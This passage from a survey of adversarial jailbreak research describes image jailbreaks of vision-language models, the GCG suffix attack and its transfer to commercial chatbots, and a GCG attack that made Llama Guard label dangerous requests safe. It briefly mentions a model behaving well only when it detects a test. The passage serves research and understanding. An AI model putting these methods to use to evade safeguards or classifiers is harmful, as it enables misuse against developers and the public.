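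The picture worked on requests far outside its original subject. On MiniGPT-4, the researchers tested 40 harmful instructions and judged ten replies to each by hand. With an ordinary photograph of a panda, the model complied with 26% of requests for attacks on particular groups of people, 49% of requests for disinformation and 50% of requests about violence or crime. With the strongest adversarial picture, the rates were 79%, 91% and 84%. Qi and colleagues compared the process to fine-tuning, in which adjusting a model's weights on a few examples can change its general behaviour. Here a few examples did so through the input alone. MiniGPT-4's refusals were already weak, as the rates for the panda show. A version of LLaVA built on the more heavily aligned LLaMA-2-Chat started much lower, but an adversarial picture still raised its share of toxic continuations on a standard test from 9% to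 52%.

The same study compared picture and text attacks. A picture took up as much room in MiniGPT-4's input as 32 tokens of text. The researchers counted about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible pictures of the size the model used, against about 10¹²⁸ texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. A text attack with the same goal took about twelve times as much computation and did worse. The model complied with requests about violence and crime less often when given the attack text than when given the panda picture. Qi and colleagues cautioned that better text searches might narrow the gap.

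They also tried to clean the pictures by adding noise and then having an image generator restore them. For the strongest type of picture, this cut the share of toxic continuations from 66% to between 31% and 34%, about the level without an attack. It helped less against some of the fainter alterations, and they did not consider it a complete solution.

For commercial chatbots, whose weights are secret, the practical danger depended on whether attacks built on one model transferred to another. Qi and colleagues found that a picture made for MiniGPT-4 raised the rate of toxic continuations from 34% to 58% in InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model, but only from 9% to 18% in the LLaMA-2 system. These were the best results from several pictures for each pair of models, and they measured toxic language, which is easier to obtain than a useful answer to a dangerous question.

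A year later, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studying more than 40 open models and looking for replies that were both harmful and helpful to the person asking. Their images always worked on the model they were made for, and refusal training did not noticeably slow the attack. The images hardly ever worked on another model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Making one image that defeated eight models at once was no harder than defeating one, but it did not help against a model outside those eight.

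The pictures transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two models had started from identical weights and one had seen additional training data, a picture made for the first raised the second's score for harmful and helpful replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 88% on the original target. The effect gradually faded with further training. An attacker with eight close relatives of the target could make a picture nearly as effective as one made for the target itself, but nobody outside a company is likely to have that many close relatives of its chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that a serious effort had largely failed to find transferable pictures, not that such pictures were impossible.

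In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that earlier jailbreak images transferred poorly, and attribute this to attacks that fit one model too closely. They report a method that makes images using only one open model, and say these images transfer to other model families better than those from previous gradient-based attacks.

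## July 2023: An automated attack that carried over to commercial chatbots

In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would break chatbots that accept only text. On 27 July six researchers published such a search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their program automatically finds a jailbreak suffix, a string of mostly meaningless words and symbols that a user pastes after a forbidden request. The program needs an open model's weights to find a suffix, but some of the suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights were secret.

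Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and Zifan Wang at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind had also led the June study. Kolter, who also worked at the Bosch Center for AI, had studied attacks on machine-learning models for years and thought he had left the subject behind. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the group first attacked an open chatbot from Meta. While they discussed the result, Wang tried the attack on ChatGPT, and to their surprise it worked. Fredrikson said they had not set out to attack commercial systems.

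### Aiming at agreement

The new attack used the same kind of loss as the June attack, one that is low when the model gives a chosen opening a high probability. The June group had targeted offensive words, while Zou and colleagues targeted a phrase in which the chatbot agrees to the request and restates it. For the chatbot that must never reveal how a film ends, the target might be "Of course, this is how the film ends". The attacker does not need to know the ending, because the target does not include it. A model that starts its reply this way usually goes on to give the ending, for the reason Wei and colleagues had proposed.

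To find one suffix for many requests, the program adds up the losses over a set of requests and a set of models:

L(s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ −log pⱼ(tᵢ | xᵢ, s)

Here s is the suffix, xᵢ is a request, tᵢ is the agreeable opening for that request, and pⱼ is the probability that model j gives to the opening. A suffix that lowers the whole sum cannot depend on the wording of any one request, just as a universal image perturbation cannot depend on any one picture. Including several models penalizes suffixes that exploit a peculiarity of one of them.

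### A shortlist from the gradient

As in June, the difficulty was that an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount. Zou and colleagues found it almost trivial to attack the embeddings instead, but the altered embeddings usually match no real token, and a public chatbot accepts only text.

They used a different gradient. The model represents each token as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary: 1 for the token itself and 0 for all the others. It can also process a mixture, such as 0.9 of one token and 0.1 of another, although a user cannot type one. The program can therefore compute how the loss would change if it mixed in a little of any other token. If the gradient is g(a) for the current token a and g(b) for a candidate b, the predicted change in loss from replacing a with b is g(b) − g(a). One backward pass through the network gives this prediction for every candidate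 at every position in the suffix.

The prediction is reliable only for small changes to the mixture, but replacing one token with another is a large change. The program therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. It puts each shortlisted token into the suffix, runs the model, and measures the actual loss.

As an invented example, suppose the opening about the film has a loss of 4.0 (a probability of 1.8%) and the shortlist for one position has three candidates.

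| Candidate | Predicted change in loss | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Measured probability of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| B | −2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.7% |
| C | −1.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 8.2% |

A program that relied on the gradient alone would choose A and make the agreeable opening less likely than before. A program that tests all three chooses C, then computes a new gradient and repeats the process. Without the gradient, it would have to test every possible replacement, which would take about 320,000 runs of the model per step for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a ten-token suffix.

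Most of these ideas came from earlier work, which Zou and colleagues credited. HotFlip (2017), an attack on programs that classify documents, always made the replacement with the best gradient, so it would have chosen A. Universal triggers (2019) were phrases, also found with gradients, that caused errors on many inputs. Some triggers made for a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one. AutoPrompt (2020) added the full test of a shortlist, but each step tested replacements at only one position, picked in advance. Zou and colleagues compared candidates from all positions in the suffix and made the single best replacement. They called this method greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. In a December talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) described it as about the simplest possible way to use a gradient.

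Zou and colleagues suggested that nobody had attacked chatbots this way earlier because researchers who attacked language software had mostly tried to fool classifiers. To show that a film-review classifier is unreliable, an attacker must alter a review without changing its meaning, because misjudging gibberish is not a convincing failure. Those researchers therefore restricted themselves to changes such as swapping in synonyms. Attacks on refusal training need no such restriction, since no text added to a request for a bomb recipe should make the chatbot provide one.

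### AdvBench and the open models

To measure success, the group built a test set called AdvBench. It contains 500 harmful strings, such as threats and abuse, and 500 harmful behaviours, which are instructions to do things like write malicious software or commit fraud. The researchers wrote 100 of the strings and 50 of the behaviours, then used an open model without refusal training to generate the rest from these examples. The attack succeeds on a string only if the model reproduces it exactly, and on a behaviour if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply.

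The exact strings are the harder test because the attacker has to control every token of an output that averages 16 tokens. For the behaviours, the group searched for one suffix using 25 requests and then tried it on 100 others. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna, which the June group had also attacked, and on LLaMA-2-Chat, a newer model from Meta with more thorough safety training. GBDA is one of the two methods from the June study. PEZ, another earlier method, searches among embeddings and converts the result to tokens.

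| Method | Vicuna, exact strings | Vicuna, new requests | LLaMA-2, exact strings | LLaMA-2, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 98% | 3% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 98% | 57% | 84% |

In June the best attack had made Vicuna produce toxic language at most 8% of the time. Although the tasks differ, the new results leave little doubt that Vicuna had seemed robust only because the attacks were weak. Zou and colleagues did not test ARCA, the stronger of the two June methods. Their comparison with AutoPrompt is the most informative because both methods ran the same number of tests per step. AutoPrompt was already good enough for ordinary requests to Vicuna, but on LLaMA-2, testing candidates from all positions more than doubled AutoPrompt's success rate.

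Oddly, GCG succeeded on only 56% of requests to LLaMA-2 when it searched for a separate suffix for each one, while a single shared suffix succeeded on 84% of requests it had never been tuned for. The two figures come from different sets of requests, but tailoring a suffix to each request evidently gave no great advantage.

AdvBench has weaknesses as a measure. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) note that 25 of its instructions contain the word "bomb", so a high score may partly reflect repeated success on the same request. They also criticise as brittle the automatic scoring that Zou and colleagues used, which looked for set phrases in the reply. A reply can contain no stock refusal phrases and still be harmless.

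### GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2

To attack the commercial systems, the group made two suffixes against two sizes of Vicuna and a third against both Vicunas and two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then sent the suffixes to the commercial models unchanged. In the slides *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, Wang, Zou and colleagues describe the procedure as two steps, attacking an open model and copying the result into a public chatbot.

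The researchers tested the attack with 388 harmful requests that they had not used in the search. The next table gives attack success rates for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two generations of Anthropic's Claude, and PaLM 2, the Google model behind the chatbot Bard.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
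| A plain instruction to open with agreement | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| The suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| At least one of these suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row gives the attacker up to four attempts per request, so a single suffix succeeded much less often than the headline figures imply. The paper's summary gives 53.6% for GPT-4, but its detailed results support only 46.9%. PaLM 2's replies varied from one attempt to the next, so the researchers examined eight for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied, which also raised its reported success rate.

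The joined suffix did best on GPT-3.5 but did worse than a single suffix on GPT-4, which often could not interpret the long string and replied with a request for clarification. Success on the black-box models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though the loss on the open models kept decreasing slowly. The search had begun to exploit features of the open models that the black-box models did not share.

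The attack almost always failed on Claude 2. The group got one of their published examples from it only by combining a suffix with a preliminary step that a person had devised. With GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed and got nearly all of them answered. These results show that a little human effort can strengthen an automatic attack, but they don't show how well the suffixes work alone.

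Zou and colleagues acknowledged that the newer models looked more robust, which is evidence against the idea that attacks will always beat alignment training. But they warned that this pattern could be misleading. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. An attack made for Vicuna was therefore likely to work better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4 or Claude 2, regardless of how good their safeguards were.

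### Disclosure and the companies' first reactions

The group told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about the attack a few days before publication. They then released the paper, their code and some of the suffixes, but held others back. On their project page they argued that the technique was simple, that similar ones had already been published, and that any determined team would have found it. Since hand-written jailbreaks were already widespread, they expected the extra harm to be small for the time being. They also doubted that companies could ever fully fix the weakness, because ten years of work had not fixed the equivalent problem in image classifiers.

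Cade Metz (2023) covered the paper in the New York Times on the day it appeared, reporting that anyone could now use "any of the leading chatbots" to produce almost unlimited harmful information. Somesh Jha, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, called the paper "a game changer" that might make the industry rethink its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* described existing safety controls as "almost useless" against the attack. This was a fair summary for GPT-3.5, but Claude 2 had refused about 98% of the requests.

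All three companies responded with general statements. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was constantly making its models more robust. A Google spokesman said Bard already had important guardrails, which the company would keep improving. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said the company was researching ways to block such attacks and that "there is more work to be done".

That day the programmer Simon Willison (2023) tried one of the published suffixes on ChatGPT, and it still worked as the paper described. By the following week, according to WIRED, the companies had blocked the suffixes in the paper but had not found a general defence. Kolter sent the magazine new suffixes that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, and said "We have thousands of these". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told WIRED he hoped the work would lead researchers to put less effort into aligning models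 and more into protecting the systems that people might use the models to attack.

Kolter was blunter in his December talk. As far as he knew, the companies had only added a filter for the exact string that had appeared in the press, probably because so many people were pasting it in. He had opened the talk with a live demonstration on the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. He warned the audience that the attack succeeded only about half the time, but it worked on the first try. The suffix was recognisably one that the paper's appendix had printed in full more than four months earlier.

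Kolter mentioned two exceptions. Claude 2 had some protection that Anthropic had since extended to Claude 1, though his group could still get past it with some manual work. Around October, the attack had also stopped working on ChatGPT for a while: the chatbot would begin a forbidden answer, then break off and decline to continue. He guessed that OpenAI had added a model to check the output and later removed it because it interfered with ordinary use, but he could not confirm this.

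Such a checking model, or safeguard classifier, can itself be attacked. Two days before Kolter's talk, Meta had released Llama Guard, a language model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Kolter's group ran GCG on it the same day and found a suffix that made it label dangerous requests as safe. Meta replied that it had not designed Llama Guard to withstand such attacks. Carlini and Wagner had found the same weakness in detectors of adversarial images in 2017. But both groups had the weights of the models they attacked, and an attacker who cannot see a company's filter has a harder task.

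### Why the suffixes transferred

By 2023 researchers knew that attacks could transfer between image classifiers, but the transfer from a small open chatbot to GPT-4 surprised even the people who found it. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, called it "extremely surprising" in WIRED. Kolter said in December that nobody knew why it happened, and he thought the models' similar architecture was very unlikely to be the reason.

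One possible explanation for the transfer was that Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT conversations. Training a model to imitate another's answers is called distillation, and attacks on image classifiers were known to transfer unusually well between a distilled model and its original. This fits the high success rate on GPT-3.5, but it does not easily explain why the attack worked on PaLM 2, which had no known connection with Vicuna. Zou and colleagues said that the best test would be to distil Claude and GPT-4 in the same way and see whether attacks on them improved. They had partly tried this by making suffixes against LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers. On average, these suffixes did better against a group of black-box models than suffixes from other sources. This was weak support, because an average does not show whether Claude itself became more vulnerable.

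Solar-Lezama and Kolter both favoured shared training data as the explanation for why the attack carried over. Companies train their models on text from many of the same websites, so the models may learn the same strange associations. Kolter connected this with a theory about images. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) had argued that pictures contain "non-robust features", patterns that mean nothing to people but help predict the correct label. Any network trained on similar pictures will tend to learn these patterns, and an attacker who manipulates one fools all the networks that rely on it. Kolter suggested that some apparently random sequences of tokens might likewise carry a meaning for language models, close to "do what I tell you". As evidence, he noted that the search had sometimes rediscovered a trick already known from hand-written jailbreaks.

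Meade and colleagues later repeated the procedure to measure how well the suffixes transferred, and tested them on 13 open models. They used a less repetitive selection from AdvBench and had Llama Guard judge the replies. They confirmed the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. Transfer among the open models was inconsistent. On average, suffixes made from Vicuna and Guanaco did not raise the rate of harmful replies for three of the models trained for safety with human or AI preferences, including the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2-Chat. Suffixes made for this version did not work reliably on the 13-billion-weight version, or vice versa.

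Even direct attacks gave uneven results. Suffixes made for the larger LLaMA-2-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. Of three suffixes made for both sizes together, two produced no harmful replies from either model. A single run is therefore a poor guide to how the attack usually performs, and Meade and colleagues urged researchers to report how many runs they had made. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples, including Vicuna, were much easier to attack. But preference training is not complete protection, because GPT-3.5 had it, like LLaMA-2-Chat, and the transferred suffixes still worked on it. The obvious reason for this exception is that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

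In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) used open models to run a version of the distillation test that Zou's group had proposed. They first tried 33 kinds of jailbreak, most of them not suffixes, on 20 models from three families. To measure how similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and checked whether both models represented the same prompts as close neighbours. Jailbreaks that were strong on one model always transferred well to very similar models. They also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so similarity is not the only cause.

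They then trained three models to imitate the answers of a model from a different family, using only answers to harmless instructions. The training made each model more similar to the one it imitated, and attacks on the imitating model then worked better on the original. This is the strongest evidence for the distillation explanation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. It also suggests that a company can't prevent this kind of imitation by having its model refuse harmful requests, since the harmless answers are enough.

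Angell and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text in general, not only gaps in safety training. Their evidence does not settle this, because two models that represent text in the same way would probably also have gaps in the same places under Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalization.

A shared base model can help jailbreaks transfer even when no chatbot was trained to imitate another. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that when several chatbots are fine-tuned from the same base model, an attacker who has that model can predict with about 75% accuracy which jailbreaks will transfer to a new chatbot in the group. That result is for descendants of one LLaMA-2 model, and is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier finding that jailbreak images transfer between near-copies.

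None of this explains why one suffix transfers better than another. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, a study that Kolter co-wrote, made 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models. For each model they calculated a "refusal direction" by averaging its internal activity on harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones:

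v = mean(a | harmful) − mean(a | harmless)

Here a is the model's activity at one layer for the last token of a prompt, written as a list of numbers. If a suffix changes a to a′, its push away from refusal is a·v − a′·v, the drop in activity along v. Suffixes with a large push transferred more often, both to other requests and to other models. Requests that produced little activity along v without a suffix were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success on every model.

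These results explain the odd LLaMA-2 figures from 2023. A suffix that strongly suppresses refusal works on many requests, regardless of which one the program used to find it. Ball and colleagues even saw suffixes that failed on the request used to find them but succeeded on others. Transfer between models was uneven, however, as suffixes from a hard-to-jailbreak version of Llama 3.2 worked better on an easier Qwen model than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama.

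Researchers partly understand how a suffix produces the push. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) analysed over a thousand suffixes made for Google's Gemma 2. A chatbot's software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply to mark the start of the chatbot's turn. The suffixes worked largely by influencing how the model processed those tokens. When the researchers blocked this influence inside the model, many jailbreaks failed, even if the reply already began with agreement. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the harmful requests in the test, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

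These findings suggest that the attack transfers because chatbots share training data and some imitate others, with a similar representation of refusal as their common weak point. Almost all the direct evidence comes from open models, though, because outsiders cannot inspect the internal activity of GPT-4 or Claude. Nobody has identified the non-robust features of text that Kolter proposed.

### The same attack on later models

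About a year after publishing the paper, Zou, Wang and colleagues wrote a retrospective, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, for Gray Swan, a security company that some of them had founded. They counted more than 400 citations and still ranked GCG and its improved versions among the best fully automatic attacks. In October 2025, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* still treated transfer as a major danger. It argued that no black-box method could produce a universal jailbreak for large frontier models, but that attackers could search for one on powerful open models and use it against closed ones.

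Measurements from June 2026 suggest that the original attack now rarely carries over to commercial models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used GCG to make suffixes against Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. Of the suffixes that had worked on Qwen3-4B, between 24% and 30% also worked on a much larger Qwen3 model. Fewer than 2% worked on either OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat more vulnerable, at 7.7% for suffixes made to work on many tasks and 1.9% for those made for a single task.

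That study tested prompt injection against AI agents, so its rates are not directly comparable with the 2023 rates for harmful requests. The researchers also did not adapt the suffixes to the new targets. Within those limits, the suffixes carried over to models closely related to the one they were made for and mostly failed on others, as the work on similarity would predict.

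## 2023 and 2024: The dispute over whether jailbreaks are an alignment problem

The attacks of June and July 2023 used much the same mathematics as attacks on image classifiers, but the researchers presented them as tests of alignment. The dispute was partly about whether anything but the presentation had changed. If nothing had, the results would belong to robustness research and matter little to alignment researchers. The dispute was also about whether a chatbot that helps a criminal is misaligned or merely misused.

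### A new label and a new question

Before 2023 the main papers were about "adversarial examples", "evasion attacks" and "robustness". In the summer of 2023 the groups of Carlini, Qi and Zou all put the word "aligned" in the titles of their attack papers. In work on images, an adversarial example had usually meant an input that caused a wrong label. Carlini and colleagues extended the term to inputs that cause harmful behaviour, and wrote that they were unifying two lines of research. In the slides for his 2023 talk, Carlini asked, "Can we use adversarial techniques to test alignment?"

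Carlini and Kolter were both open about where the techniques came from. At an alignment workshop in December 2023, Kolter said of his return to adversarial attacks that "just when you think you're out, they pull you back in". In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to a similar audience, Carlini introduced himself by saying "I'm a computer security person" and guessed that he was among the people in the room who knew least about alignment. His 2023 slides ended with a reason for the work that does not depend on alignment, which is that the security of a system matters a lot once everyone uses it.

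Co-authorship and publication venues give less support to the idea of a sudden relabelling. Hendrycks, Carlini, Steinhardt and Schulman had written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* together in 2021, and Redwood Research had borrowed adversarial training for its story filter in 2022. Jailbreak papers also continued to appear at machine-learning conferences, and the alignment workshops gave them an additional audience.

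In July 2023, the same month as the suffix attack, *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) discussed many of the same failures as a computer security problem rather than an alignment problem. The paper used "censorship" for any method by which a company restricts its chatbot's inputs or outputs.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe why researchers might apply the label "safety" too broadly. They wrote that people tend to count anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety work, and that grant applicants have a reason to describe ordinary research in terms of safety. But they were discussing research that makes models more capable, and they gave no example from work on jailbreaks. Most of the group worked at the Center for AI Safety, which also had a co-author on the suffix paper. They classified jailbreaks under "Security" and used "Alignment"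 only for tests of how well a chatbot satisfies people's preferences.

The question had changed more than the methods. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the older question as

max over x̃ in C(x) of d( f(x), f(x̃) )

Here f is the model, C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use in place of x, and d measures how far the output has moved. For a classifier of small photographs, C(x) might contain every picture within 8/255 of the original at each pixel, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. For a chatbot, C(x) has no boundary, and there is no agreed formula for d.

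Researchers who study jailbreaks ask whether any input can make a model give a reply that the developer meant to rule out. The answer depends on what the developer wanted, which was not an issue in image classification, where the correct answer was a label such as "cat". Schwinn and colleagues give copyright as an example. Some tests count reproducing protected text as a security failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid this, and those models will copy text without any attack. A low score may therefore reflect a developer's choice rather than a weakness.

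Their comparison of the two kinds of research, as of early 2025, runs roughly as follows.

| | Image classifiers | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | clear, such as the correct label | alignment and robustness mixed together |
| Automatic attacks | generally reliable | weak |
| Usual access | white-box, open models | often black-box, commercial models |
| Limits on the attacker | easy to state but incomplete | none |
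| Evaluation | standardised | differs between studies |

The complaint about relabelling is fair for the optimisation methods but incomplete. Researchers were now testing whether a model keeps to its developer's intentions, which is at least part of what alignment means.

### The case for an alignment problem

Those who see jailbreaks as alignment failures argue that refusal is a value developers trained into the model, so if it fails under attack, the training was shallow. They also argue that when a determined attacker cannot break the model, this is good evidence that it will not fail by chance, and that a single failure does more harm as models become more capable.

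Refusal is a trained value under the narrow definition of alignment, which counts a chatbot as having failed if it explains how to build a bomb, no matter who asked. But refusal is only a small sample of a model's behaviour. Kolter told the workshop that training had not erased the dangerous knowledge but only "plastered over" it with an intention not to reveal it. A model's ethical knowledge may also not carry over into its behaviour. Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models did better on a test of everyday ethical knowledge, but were also more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer.

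Training that fails under attack may not be shallow. An image classifier that mislabels an altered picture of a cat still recognises almost every ordinary one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR AI, points out that people are vulnerable too, since some cult members have given up their possessions, their liberty and even their lives. That does not mean they had no values before they joined. A jailbreak does show that a model's refusal depends on features of the conversation that a user can change. Finding out whether anything deeper lies behind the refusal requires examining the inside of the model, which researchers began to do in 2024.

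In December 2022, Scott Alexander used ChatGPT's failures to argue on Astral Codex Ten that punishing a model for one fault encourages another, because a model punished for unhelpful answers will give more false ones, and a model punished for false answers will give more offensive ones. He added that a smart AI that did not want to be punished might work out what was happening and find a way round the training. A jailbreak is not evidence of this, because the user, rather than the AI, finds the way round. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) considered more generally what the limits of existing techniques imply for aligning more capable systems.

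### What a failed attack proves

Carlini gave alignment researchers a reason to study attackers even if they do not expect any. He argued that if a determined adversary cannot make a model deceive its user, the model is unlikely to discover how to do so by chance. The same argument appears in the 2019 guidelines for image defences.

The inference can be badly wrong when the attack is poor, as Carlini demonstrated in the talk. He tested a defence for image classifiers that a leading security conference had published that year. The defended network classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. When he ran the attack that the defenders had supplied, accuracy on a sample of pictures rose to 100%. An attack should not make a classifier more accurate, so he changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

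For text the problem was worse. Carlini and colleagues had found in June 2023 that the better of two existing attacks solved only 11.1% of puzzles that were certain to have a solution. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a chatbot has a weakness of some kind and that it has none. He runs an attack that would find an existing weakness 11.1% of the time, and it fails. The probability that the weakness exists is now

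(0.5 × 0.889) / (0.5 × 0.889 + 0.5) = 47%

He has learned almost nothing from the attack's failure. If the attack found existing weaknesses 99% of the time, the same failure would have reduced the probability of a weakness from 50% to about 1%.

A successful attack does not show how often a model will fail by accident. A person typing 20 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 would produce a particular suffix about once in 10⁹⁰ attempts. Many other suffixes would also work, but an attacker who finds one does not learn how many there are.

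The argument also covers only the failure that the attacker looked for. A search for inputs that elicit bomb recipes does not test whether a model would mislead its developers about its own work. A capable model with aims of its own also would not fail at random, since it might behave well whenever it noticed signs of a test. A search would be reassuring about deception only if the attacker tried to elicit it in conditions that the model could not tell from real use.

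Carlini thought language models might turn out to be easier to defend than image classifiers, because there are far fewer possible texts than possible pictures. He was more worried that nobody would be able to check a language model's defences. He said he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but he did not think anyone in the world could do that for a language model.

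### What a single failure costs

Carlini and colleagues had written that a single failure of a very advanced model could be devastating, if the alignment researchers who fear an existential risk are right. Kolter conceded that a doubtful tutorial on hotwiring a car was no great danger and that the web held much worse, but he thought this objection would weaken as models improved. Ren and colleagues provide some support for his view. They compared the general capability of chat models with their scores on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons, and found that the two rose together, with a correlation of 87.5%.

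The public availability of the information therefore limits the harm from a weak chatbot more than the harm from a strong one. Tests that ask for public information can still be useful, because a request for a car-theft tutorial can stand in for something worse, as injuries in fiction did in Redwood's project.

### Misuse is not misalignment

On 1 December 2023, eight days before Kolter's talk, the newsletter AI Snake Oil published the fullest statement of the case against treating jailbreaks as an alignment problem. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argued that alarm about jailbreaks came from misunderstanding the purpose of alignment training, which was to stop chatbots from producing offensive or biased text for users who had not asked for it. By that measure, they argued, it had been a great success, and without it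 a product like ChatGPT could not have reached ordinary consumers. Jailbreaks are deliberate, and they wrote that it is silly to hold the developer responsible if a user tricks a chatbot into insulting him.

They then divided deliberate attackers by their resources. A government can train its own model. A fraudster or terrorist group with a small budget can pay someone to train the refusals out of an open model. Neither has much need to jailbreak ChatGPT, so the authors wanted society to defend the likely targets, such as social media and software. That leaves casual users, such as a teenager who wants to harass a classmate. Refusal is a useful barrier against them, and a company can also scan its logs for known suffixes and block accounts.

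Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the point in *AI safety is not a model property* (Berkman Klein Center, 2024), comparing the search for a model that nobody can misuse to the search for a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

Their argument is strong for fraud and disinformation, where an older open model is good enough. It is weaker for tasks that only the most capable closed models can do, because an attacker has no substitute if the model refuses. They also argued that people using AI would become dangerous well before an AI with its own aims did. They concluded that if alignment cannot stop these people, it hardly matters whether it can stop the AI. That does not follow, because better-secured software and social media would help against outsiders but might do little about an AI that a company has already given access to its systems.

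Much of the disagreement is about whose intentions count. A jailbroken chatbot disobeys its developer and obeys its user. People who define alignment by the developer's intentions will call this an alignment failure, while those who define it by the user's will call it misuse. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the second kind of danger the "bad principal problem", in which a powerful AI is faithfully aligned to a malicious person. Making such an AI more obedient would make things worse.

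Some writers have gone further and suggested that progress on alignment helps malicious users in general. Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that systems that are easier to align are also easier for criminals to control. Kirk-Giannini's *Is Alignment Unsafe?* gives reasons to doubt this. *The AI Alignment Paradox* makes the related claim that a more virtuous model is easier to make vicious.

Narayanan and colleagues conceded that the defence that the model was only doing what its user asked does not cover prompt injection, in which the model acts against both its user and its developer. They thought the right comparison for an ordinary chatbot was content moderation on social media, where a single error seldom does much damage. But they accepted the comparison with software security, where a single failure can be catastrophic, for an assistant with access to personal data. They also said alignment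 would matter more as AI systems gained autonomy.

### Why a perfect filter is impossible

Glukhov and colleagues used computability theory to study misuse. Suppose a company wants a filter that blocks harmful programs and lets all others through. Rice's theorem, a standard result from the 1950s, implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is harmful. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but the difficulty of detecting viruses shows that the practical problem is hard too.

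They also proved a result for replies of limited length. If a model can apply any reversible transformation that a user describes, such as a cipher, and the filter does not know which transformations the user can undo, any innocent-looking reply could be a disguised version of a forbidden one. A filter that treats a disguised text as equivalent to the original would then have to allow everything or nothing. The models of 2023 often made mistakes when following such instructions, so the result described a worst case more than a typical user, and it cannot be used to predict how often a real filter will fail.

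Even a filter that judged each reply perfectly would miss a harmful project split into parts that are each harmless alone. A user who knows how the parts fit together can ask for them in different conversations. The group therefore recommended ordinary security measures such as monitoring users and controlling who has access.

At least one kind of misuse is a security problem and not an alignment problem. When someone combines harmless answers into something harmful, the model has done nothing that its developers wanted it to refuse. Better values would not have helped, because the model had no way to know what the answers were for.

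### Do robustness scores measure capability?

Another objection is that robustness may improve by itself as models become more intelligent and harder to fool. If so, robustness research is a form of capability research, and safety researchers could leave it to the companies. Ren and colleagues examined this possibility across a wide range of safety tests.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, rescaled each to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and looked for the weighted sum that varied most across the models:

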